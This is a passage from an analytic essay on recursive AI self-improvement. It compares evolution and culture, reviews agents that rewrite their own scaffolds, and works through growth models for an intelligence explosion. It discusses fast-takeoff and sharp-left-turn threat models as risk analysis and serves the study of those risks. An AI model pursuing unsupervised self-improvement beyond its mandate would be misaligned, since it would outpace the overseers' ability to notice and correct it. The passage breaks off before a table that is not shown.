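His main evidence is how developers use computing power. Evolution discarded the results of each lifetime of learning and then adjusted the genome slightly. Developers, by contrast, devote a lot of computing power to a single large training run and use small models to prepare for it. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Developers do train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest, so recovering that work would make little difference.

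Pope accepts the third premise, that culture let humans progress much faster than their genes changed. He denies that this speed-up gives any reason to expect a similar one in AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems begin to do most AI research or gather new training data much faster than people can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human transition to culture.

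In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's claim that forecasters should stop citing evolution. He argues that this standard would also rule out almost every historical comparison whose causes they understand. Pope replied that he had meant to reject two specific kinds of argument, one of which treats the human jump as evidence of a coming AI jump. Mowshowitz's objection has some merit, because a good explanation of an event doesn't make everything else about it irrelevant. Comparing humans with chimpanzees still suggests that modest changes to a brain can have very large effects.

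Pope also has to explain why only humans got past the bottleneck. Songbirds learn songs from older birds, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching adults, but neither has built up anything like science. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the whole exchange, Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended progress has three ingredients: producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Pope shows that language models, like humans, can absorb ideas in large quantities. Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out selection and accumulation, and so can't rule out a jump when AI systems acquire them.

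Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense. A comment under Pope's essay cites AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength within days. AlphaZero had an advantage that most researchers lack, since it could tell instantly from the rules of chess whether it had won. Proof-checking software allows similar verification in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for military strategy or running a business.

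Pope might answer that an AI in those fields would have to wait for experiments. Byrnes replies that good judgment greatly reduces the number of experiments needed, and that some scientists have always learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that judgment could replace most experiments, or how quickly an AI would develop that judgment.

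In January 2025, Byrnes thought the sharp left turn had not yet happened. He noted, half-jokingly, that as far as he knew, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several, but proofs are the easiest case for his argument because a computer can check them.

His point about accumulation is the more serious challenge to Pope. A scientist who finds that a belief is false can drop it for good, and the next generation can learn from a corrected textbook. The language models available when Byrnes wrote could use a new insight only while it remained in the text they were working with, unless developers trained them further. Much of what a model worked out during a task was therefore lost when the task ended, which resembles the bottleneck that Pope says AI development lacks. How much an AI would gain from removing this bottleneck depends on which parts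 of the system can keep what it learns and how quickly those parts can change.

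## Which parts of an AI system can be changed quickly

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so if it finds a better one, it can copy it into its own code and think better from then on. Step 3 of the argument, that an AI past the threshold can direct changes to itself, is easiest to believe about a system like this, in which every ability corresponds to code that somebody wrote.

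Most abilities of today's leading systems don't correspond to specific lines of code. A programmer who wants a noughts-and-crosses program to block an opponent writes a line that looks for two of the opponent's marks and an empty square. A neural network that has learned the game contains no such line. It turns the board into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies and adds them using other numbers called *weights* to produce a move. Gradient descent set these weights during training. Blocking depends on many weights together, and each of them may affect other moves too. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody chose their values.

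*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent as a pair made up of the model's weights and the scaffold. An AI can rewrite the scaffold as it would any other program, and can read through a change before testing it. To change the weights, it normally has to train the model further or train a new one.

The table gives rough times for each layer of a system.

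| What changes | Time to make and test a change | When the system benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffold | Minutes to hours | At once |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Hours to days | When fine-tuning ends |
| Training code and data | Minutes to days, on small models | Mostly with the next training run |
| All weights, by retraining | Months | When the new model is ready |
| Chips | Years | When factories deliver them |

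### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Asking a model to revise its answer is the quickest way to get a better result, but the improvement disappears when the task ends. Changes to the scaffold persist, as Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Several research groups have therefore built agents that edit their own scaffolds.

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The system started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and view or replace whole files. In each round, it picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.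 A language model read the records of a task the agent had failed and proposed one improvement. The agent wrote this improvement into its own code, and the new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

After 80 rounds of modification, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, up from 20% at the start. The useful changes let the agent view selected lines of a file, replace short pieces of text, and try several solutions before choosing one. The model's weights, the tests and the rules for choosing which agent to modify did not change.

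When the original agent made all the modifications instead, the score still reached 39%. So 19 of the 30 points gained did not require an agent that improved itself, and the other 11 are some evidence that better coding agents also make better modifications. Only about half of the new versions (51.3%) could still edit code, and only a third could when the original agent made the modifications. The conservative constraint therefore applies even in a program far smaller than Linux, though here a fatal change led only to a failed test. The archive also helped. The line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent, and when the team kept only the latest working version, the score reached just 23%.

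In that system, a fixed procedure decided what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent rewrite this procedure too. The gain on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, was about the same as with the fixed procedure. To test whether the procedure itself had improved, the team took agents that had evolved while reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, and gave them 50 attempts to build a program for grading olympiad mathematics. The evolved procedures made substantial progress, while the original typically made none. They had added features such as a memory of earlier attempts, which are useful for improving almost anything.

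This is some of the clearest evidence that a system can get better at improving, but the system started from a very low level. The first grading program scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The team says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system that borrows further from genetics. Earlier systems usually modified an agent in response to a single failure. This one can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. In the second case, the weaker agent identifies what the stronger one did better and writes its own version. This resembles recombination, because a useful trait can pass from one line of descent to another. Without this exchange between agents, the final Polyglot score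 fell from 93% to 75%. This supports the earlier point that a search can go faster if each test provides more information than whether a variant passed.

| System | What it could rewrite | Score before and after | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | SWE-bench: 20.0% to 50.0%; Polyglot: 14.2% to 30.7% | About 2 weeks and $22,000 for SWE-bench |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the improvement procedure | Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7% | 80 rounds |
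| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own code | SWE-bench: 68.3% to 78.3%; Polyglot: 50.8% to 93.2% | 96 and 40 hours, on eight H100 chips |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | AI research tasks: 0.703 to 0.778 | 8 days |

These scores come from different samples of tasks and different models, so they show how much each system improved but not which system is best. The weights stayed fixed in every case.

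*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², the last system in the table and the closest of the four to automated AI research. Its tasks include training models and improving the scaffolds of other agents, and it keeps a rewrite only if the new agent scores higher on data it has never seen. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four further benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the company's own research agent, which had taken two years of human work. One of these benchmarks involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection.

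Eight days is impressively short compared with two years, but the run built on those two years of work, since its starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier human design. The company's own agent wrote all 99 rewrites, and the agents being improved never did any of the editing. The run therefore automated improvement, but the improvement was not recursive in the sense used here.

The team then tested recursion by putting an improved agent in charge of the rewriting. Over three runs of 50 rewrites, the average final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the company's agent was in charge. The improved agent seemed to reach its score in fewer steps, but three runs were too few to be sure, and more would have cost too much. The result matters because gains compound only if each improvement makes the next one easier. If better agents are no better at improving agents, the gains only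 add up, like the interest in Yudkowsky's bond example when the investor spends it.

An AI can write a change to its scaffold in minutes, but these systems produced a tested version only once every two to four hours. AIDE² kept one rewrite in 14, or one improvement every 27 hours. Testing also accounted for most of the cost. A full 60-task test of one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $350. The average round cost less, at $275, because broken versions failed early, which made them cheaper to test.

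### How far a fixed model can go

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare a model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more, but they don't make the hands more dexterous. If a given model cannot exceed some quality *B* with any scaffold, and the agent starts at quality *V*₀, then the gains *g* from successive rounds must satisfy

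*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀.

An agent that starts at 68% and cannot pass 80% can gain at most 12 points, however many rounds it runs. Its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, although a good new tool can bring a burst of progress first. Running more copies of the agent may not help much either. In one of the team's tests, 30 agents from a single model family attempted the same 55 tasks. They tended to fail on the same tasks, so a majority of the agents failed on 42% of them.

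The team acknowledges that it assumes the limit *B* exists, and nobody can calculate its value for a real model. Human history suggests that it could be very high. People went from farming to spaceflight with nearly the same brains by improving things outside their brains, such as writing, instruments and institutions. A model with fixed weights might do something similar if its scaffold stored what it learned.

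A model with fixed weights has to reread its notes for every task, whereas a person who studies a subject for years changes their brain. This rereading is a bottleneck. AIDE²'s first agent put its full history into each prompt. The final agent used short summaries, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

Comparing the experiments suggests that, so far, the model matters more than the scaffold. The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent, which used a small open model from 2026, solved 68% of its SWE-bench tasks before modifying itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a leading model from 2024, reached only 50% after two weeks of self-modification. The task samples and starting scaffolds differed, but the 18-point gap is large, and newer models seem to have brought more progress than self-modification did.

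Improvements to the scaffold still help when the model changes. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved their best agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the original scaffold on the same model. So an AI would not have to redo all of its work on the scaffold after each retraining.

### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model a little further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, so the model can use what it has learned without reading notes. This is one way to avoid the problem Byrnes described, in which a model loses an insight when a task ends.

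A model can produce its own training examples. In STaR, a method included in Liu and colleagues' survey, a model writes out solutions to problems, a filter keeps those that reach the right answer, and the developers fine-tune the model on them. The improved model can then solve harder problems, and the process repeats. Later systems also generate the problems and check the answers by running code.

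AI agents can now manage such training too. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent that used automatic alerts to follow a training run. Twelve hours into the work, it noticed that the model's answers were reaching the length limit, and by checking how far the text could be compressed, it found that many were stuck repeating themselves. This happened when the model always chose the likeliest next word, as most of the tests required, whereas in training its choices were partly random. The agent read the training software, rewrote the relevant part so that some of the training matched the tests, and continued training.

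Fine-tuning stops producing gains when the model has no successes to learn from. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a one in 100,000 chance, the probability of at least one success falls to 0.1%. Fine-tuning can therefore turn an occasional success into a reliable skill much more easily than it can create a skill from nothing.

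Poor training examples are another danger. In their work on introspection, Zhang and colleagues discuss *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety and accuracy. Filtering out wrong answers helps in mathematics and programming, where a computer can recognise wrong answers.

### Training code and data

The code that trains a model is an ordinary program, so an AI can edit it as easily as it can edit a scaffold. Most such edits make the next model better or cheaper to train, but they don't improve the one already running.

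In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent spend two days trying to improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). That is about ten useful changes a day, with nobody choosing what to try. Applied together to a larger but still fairly small model, the changes made training 11% faster. The agent could change only the training code, so its own weights stayed fixed, and the model it trained was far too small to replace it.

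Two later studies had similar success and also found where such loops stall. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports improvements to three training programs, two for language and one for recognising images. *AutoScientists* (2026) used Karpathy's benchmark, in which each experiment is a five-minute training run on one chip. Teams of agents reached a given error rate in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In another comparison, the single agent found no improvement in 100 experiments. The teams then found one by changing the order of two steps, which the single agent had never proposed. The single agent had therefore stalled while improvements were still possible, and a more capable or more varied set of agents could take the loop further.

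AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has the best-documented effect on a leading company's own training. It is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models write variants of a piece of code and an automatic test scores them. Engineers choose the code and write the test, and the language models don't change during the search.

AlphaEvolve improved a *kernel*, a small routine that does much of the arithmetic, in the software that trains Google's Gemini models. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so this was a feedback loop. The kernel became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025). That would save about 22 hours in a three-month training run.

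The gap between 23% and 1% shows why a single improvement has a limited effect. If a component takes up a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the time saved is

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

With *s* = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, *f* is about 5%, which is this kernel's share of the training time. Making the kernel infinitely fast would save only that share, and AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other components to save more. If each round of work cut the remaining training time by 1%, halving the original time would take 69 rounds.

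AlphaEvolve's other results took effect sooner. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power on average, according to Google Cloud. It also made one version of FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster. Changes like these can make models already in use faster or cheaper to run, but not more capable. AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks to days, but a faster search cannot shorten the training run that follows.

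These figures are from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then. Agents that could redesign the whole training process would not be limited to the 5% available from a single kernel, but their discoveries would still take effect only in a new model.

### Retraining and chips

Retraining allows the largest changes. A developer can alter the *architecture* (the arrangement of the network's parts), the size of the model and everything it learns from. However, the new model usually starts from random weights, because weights that work in one architecture are of little use in a very different one. Developers can transfer some knowledge by having the old model write training material for the new one, and can sometimes adapt existing weights to a slightly different design. A full training run for a leading model takes three months or more, so retraining could take up most of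 the cycle time.

A better AI design running on the same chips can still use only the same amount of arithmetic per day. Better chips raise that limit, but they take longer. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. Google's designers checked the change and included it in a future chip, VentureBeat reported. Editing the circuit description may have taken no longer than editing any other code, but no AI could benefit until factories had made the chips and Google had installed them. Chip designs are in turn limited to what existing factories can make.

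A self-improving AI could work on all of these layers at once, so the slowest would not delay the rest. For example, it could improve its scaffold every day while a new model trained. In experiments so far, quick changes have brought useful but limited gains, and slower changes have then allowed further gains.

### Editing weights by design

An AI would escape much of this pattern if it could rewrite its own weights the way Yudkowsky's imagined AI rewrites its memory algorithm. It could then add a new ability in an afternoon, without a training run. The main obstacle is understanding what the weights do. Access is a smaller problem, because the weights are a file that a developer could let an AI agent read and change.

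Even a single *neuron*, a unit that combines weighted inputs and passes on a result, can be hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated concepts. Changing such a neuron to correct one behaviour could disturb others.

Suppose 90% of a model's neurons each had one main job. Step 3 would then be more plausible for trained networks, because an AI could look for the neurons behind a recurring mistake and adjust them, as a programmer fixes a bug. But an ability usually depends on many neurons. If it depended on 20, and each independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 did would be about 12%. The AI would also need to know how the neurons work together, which a list of their jobs wouldn't show.

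Building a new ability into a network by editing it directly is harder than finding one it already has. Similarly, biologists know what many individual genes do, but nobody can write a genome for a new kind of animal. Direct edits also have to improve on the results of gradient descent, which has already adjusted every weight in whatever direction reduced errors. After a long training run, few easy gains on the training data remain. Direct editing is more likely to help where the training objective was wrong, or where a better arrangement is too different from the present one for small steps to reach. It could also help indirectly, by showing researchers why a model fails and what to change in the next training run.

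Evolutionary methods can also change weights. Zhang and colleagues mention a system called GENOME that applies these methods to a small set of extra weights attached to a model. This avoids having to understand the weights, but gives up the advantage of designing changes deliberately.

### Genomes, programs and brains

A trained network has much in common with a genome. An automatic process shaped each according to results, and nobody planned the details. One weight can affect many abilities, as one gene can affect many traits, so training that improves one skill may damage another.

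Even ordinary code can, like a genome, accumulate parts whose function is unclear if an automatic search writes it. AIDE²'s final agent included a rule for rejecting results that scored high only by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the agent's decisions, they found that the rule had never changed which result it chose. They could not tell which of the agent's other parts mattered and which were left over from earlier rewrites. Self-improvement by trial and error could therefore make software harder to understand.

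The most important difference between weights and genes is how they change. In the earlier example from Fisher's model, only 2.3% of random mutations helped an organism with 400 traits. With 35 billion weights in place of 400 traits, almost no random changes would help. Networks of that size learn anyway, because gradient descent calculates a useful direction for all the weights together. The "cost of complexity" that Orr described therefore doesn't apply to training. Developers can also copy a network exactly, save it before a risky change, or discard it and start again, none of which natural selection can do with a genome.

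On these points, trained networks are much easier to improve than genomes, as step 2 claims, though they are harder to edit than programs. But the weights may be the wrong thing to compare with genes. Pope compares the weights to the connections in a brain, which change with learning. On that view, the training code, a short description of a system that learns, is closer to the genome, and the scaffold with its stored notes corresponds to culture.

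This second comparison fits the timescales better. A mutation in an animal's egg or sperm can improve brain development only in its offspring. Similarly, an AI that discovered a much better architecture would usually have to train a successor to use it. But training would take months, while a human takes 20 years to grow up, and the successor's design would come from research instead of chance.

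## How the time per cycle bounds growth

Training a successor can improve an AI far more than editing its scaffold, but a developer can edit a scaffold hundreds of times during one training run. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to favour quick changes because their gains compound. His example compares an investment that grows 1.001-fold every hour with one that grows 100-fold once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the first investment passes 100-fold after 192 days and grows about 6,300-fold (1.001^8,760) by the end of the year.

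A short cycle is an advantage only while the gains are large enough and keep coming. At 1.0001-fold per hour, a year's growth is 2.4-fold, much less than the yearly investment's. Yudkowsky expected improvements to code to run out at some point, but he thought they could first make an AI capable enough to invent much faster ways of building hardware.

### Prompt and delayed reactions

Yudkowsky called the takeoff he had in mind "prompt supercritical", a term from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms, releasing more neutrons. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1, but if it is above 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows exponentially.

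How fast a chain reaction grows also depends on how long each round takes. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they emerge as soon as an atom splits. About 0.6% are delayed because they come from the later breakdown of the fragments. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining chain reaction, with a multiplication factor of 1.0006. At that factor, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds. Prompt neutrons alone gave a factor of only 0.9946, so the delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

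Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, or about 14 doublings, and then shut it down. With prompt neutrons alone, 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. The gain per round is the same in both cases, but the reaction with prompt neutrons alone is 1,200 times faster.

To call AI "prompt supercritical" is to claim that each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to replace it, and that quick changes can do this without waiting for slow ones such as new chip factories. The second claim is doubtful for changes to the scaffold, since agents that rewrote their own scaffolds made limited gains while the model stayed fixed. If quick changes fall just short of sustaining themselves and retraining makes up the difference, AI would behave like Fermi's reactor and keep improving at a pace that depended on retraining. The reactor isn't evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky didn't offer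 it as such, but it shows that a self-sustaining feedback loop can be slow.

### Growth as a continuous process

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement ignore the separate rounds and treat growth as continuous. If *A* measures the AI's ability, the usual equation is

growth rate of *A* = d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*.

The constant *k* sets the starting pace. The exponent *p* determines how much a better AI speeds up further progress. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before, so *p* also decides the shape of the curve:

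| *p* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Growth of *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | In a straight line |
| ½ | 1.41 times | With the square of time |
| 1 | The same | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | Infinite after 7.7 times the first doubling time |
| 2 | 0.5 times | Infinite after twice the first doubling time |

When *p* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. In the model, ability then reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called *singular growth*. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that setting *p* to 2 was enough to produce this result. He then solved the equation for exponents closer to 1 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003). If *A* and *k* both start at 1, ability reaches infinity at time 1/(*p* − 1), which is 1 for an exponent of 2, 10 for 1.1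 and 1,000 for 1.001. The date moves further away as *p* falls, but it remains finite until *p* reaches 1.

To see where *p* comes from, consider a *software intelligence explosion*, which means accelerating AI progress driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives the exponent from a standard economic model of research:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

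Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output, because they duplicate one another's work. If *β* is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *L* equals the stock of chips times *A*, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Substituting that product for *L* gives *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is singular if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it. With the illustrative values *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, *p* is 1.2.

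Ord notes that this equation describes an explosion of labour, since *A* is the number of researchers the chips can run, not how clever they are. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular. If the growth rate is proportional to *A* log *A*, the second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. The total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, has no upper limit, because ⅓ + ¼ is more than ½, and so is the sum of the next four terms, and of the next eight. *A* therefore grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite in a finite time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, Moravec found that squaring the logarithmic factor was enough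 to make *A* infinite in a finite time.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. The equations are useful if they describe growth well over a large range of ability before some other limit takes over.

### Growth in separate cycles

Feedback takes time, but continuous equations assume that an improvement starts to produce further improvements immediately. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl of feedback rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter, but an AI that has to train its successor may take months over each one. The *cycle time* is the time an AI feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. Ord, who calls it "generation time", shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

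If *p* = 2, *k* = 1 and *A* starts at 1, ability in the continuous version of the equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each unit is instead a complete cycle, at the end of which the AI adds *A*² to its ability, then ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows faster each cycle but is still finite after any number of cycles.

Any loop with a shortest possible cycle time can gain only a finite amount in a given period, however fast the gains grow. If no cycle can take less than a day, an AI can complete at most 365 in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total gain is finite.

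For growth to be singular, the AI must therefore complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The cycle times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without bound.

If the first condition fails, the AI can complete only a limited number of cycles by any given date. Each cycle adds a finite gain, so the AI's ability on that date is finite. If the second condition fails, the AI's total improvement never exceeds some fixed limit, such as 20 points, even over infinitely many cycles.

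If both conditions hold and the cycle times add up to four years, the AI passes every level of ability within four years. The gains add up without bound, so for any level, however high, some cycle must take the AI past it, and that cycle ends before the four years are over.

A constant gain of 1 point per cycle is sufficient if the cycle times shrink fast enough. Even very large gains cannot make up for cycle times that shrink too slowly.

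However, whether growth is singular does not determine how fast takeoff is, as two of Ord's examples show when worked out in years. In one, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability by 2^*A*. The cycle times add up without limit, so growth is not singular, but ability still rises from 1 to a 620-digit number in 25 months. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to ability. This growth is singular, but ability takes about 100 years to reach infinity and rises only from 1 to about 3 in the first 25 months.

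A minimum cycle time therefore rules out singular growth but not a fast takeoff. The longer the cycle, the larger the gain each cycle must bring. To become 1,000 times better in a year, an AI with a one-day cycle needs a gain of 1.9% per cycle. With a one-month cycle it needs 78%, and with a three-month cycle it has to become 5.6 times better every cycle.

### Solomonoff's example

A simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how shrinking cycles lead to infinity. In Ord's version, computing speed doubles after two years of research. AI systems do the research and run on the computers they improve, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

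2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Ten doublings make computers 1,024 times faster, and the tenth finishes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. The infinitely many doublings that remain would all have to happen in that time.

If part of the work always takes a fixed time, the doublings stop getting shorter. The table shows how long ten doublings would then take.

| Shortest possible doubling | Time for ten doublings |
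|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years |
| 3 months | 5.3 years |
| 1 year | 11 years |

All three minimums prevent singular growth, but how much they delay the thousandfold improvement depends on their length. A minimum of one month hardly delays it, while a minimum of one year nearly triples the wait. New chips take years to design and manufacture, so even the last row is probably optimistic for hardware.

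The original model also included money. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two years once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones. If a year's spending at that point would buy enough AI to match the whole human computer science community, his equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years.

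Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped applying, but he thought growth of at least 100-fold was very likely in the 11-year case. He also recognised that his result depended on the cost of computing continuing to fall, which in the past had required radically new technologies. Ord adds that progress in chips has needed more and more researchers and capital.

Moravec later found that growth can be singular without an exponential speed-up. If speed rises in proportion to the number of cycles, so that the tenth set of machines is ten times as fast as the first, the cycle times add up without limit and growth isn't singular. If speed instead rises with the square of the number of cycles, so that the tenth set is 100 times as fast, the cycle times add up to about 1.6 times the length of the first cycle.

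### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development range from seconds for changing the scaffold, to months for improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model), to decades for replacing today's chip-printing technology. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. AI might shorten the longer ones considerably, but each probably has some minimum length.

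If each cycle multiplies ability by about the same factor, an intelligence explosion would then go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth.
2. AI does more of the research and the cycle time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The cycle time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

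An AI that improves by 50% each cycle becomes 1.5 times better each year if a cycle takes one year. If the cycle time falls to one month, it becomes about 130 times better each year and stays at that pace through the third phase. If each cycle adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase is linear.

The ceiling in the fourth phase could be lower than the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Ord notes that growth could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or even because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

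Slower forms of growth could also be dangerous. Ord warns that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice each problem and respond. If human researchers would need three years to get from the threshold to AI far beyond human ability, research at ten times the speed would take less than four months, which is a fast takeoff. If they would need 30 years, the same speed-up would give a slow takeoff of three years. So a fast takeoff doesn't require research to keep accelerating, if the initial speed-up is large enough relative to the amount of research remaining.

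### Reading an explosion from data

Evidence that AI progress is accelerating cannot show that growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year and keep accelerating, but it would never reach infinity at a finite date. Whether growth is singular depends on every future cycle, so researchers cannot determine it from past cycles unless they already know which equation applies.

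Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, tested on text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

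This could be the start of Ord's second phase, with AI shortening the cycle, or a single jump to a faster steady pace, perhaps from larger models or one good idea. The two cannot be distinguished from a graph of loss alone. Measurements of the cycle time would help more, and Ord suggests that leading developers might have to report theirs.

The measure can also change the apparent shape of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Switching between these scales cannot turn finite growth into singular growth, because if one measure reaches infinity, so does the other.

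Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI makes a mistake once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and then never. The average number of tasks between mistakes has become infinite, but the AI's reliability on those tasks has only risen from 99% to 100%. A claim about singular growth therefore means little unless we know which measure is growing.

### What retraining does to the pace

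Retraining is the obvious candidate for a long cycle in AI development. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives two estimates of how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion driven by software, one from a simple theoretical argument and one from a spreadsheet. He calls the work a rough research note.

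The theoretical argument starts with how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Davidson's central estimate is about five, which corresponds to *p* = 1.2 and means that software must become about 32 times as efficient before it improves twice as fast. The number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten.

That calculation leaves out retraining. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a developer also has to halve the length of the training run, which it can do by using one doubling of efficiency for speed. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing power to produce an equally good model, the developer can finish in half the time on the same chips instead of training a better model. This raises the total from five doublings to six, so progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer. Retraining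 has a much larger effect in a very explosive case, where one doubling of software would have been enough, because it raises the requirement to two.

Waiting for training runs slows progress only modestly, because research continues during a run. If researchers double the efficiency of training every month, a developer that starts a new run every three months can use three doublings at once, an eightfold gain. Over a year it still benefits from 12 doublings. It loses some compounding, because for three months at a time the old model does research that a better one could have done faster.

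Davidson's spreadsheet gives a larger slowdown. Its model starts just after developers have trained the first AI that can do all AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Without retraining, the AI can use each new algorithm at once. With retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to further training. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

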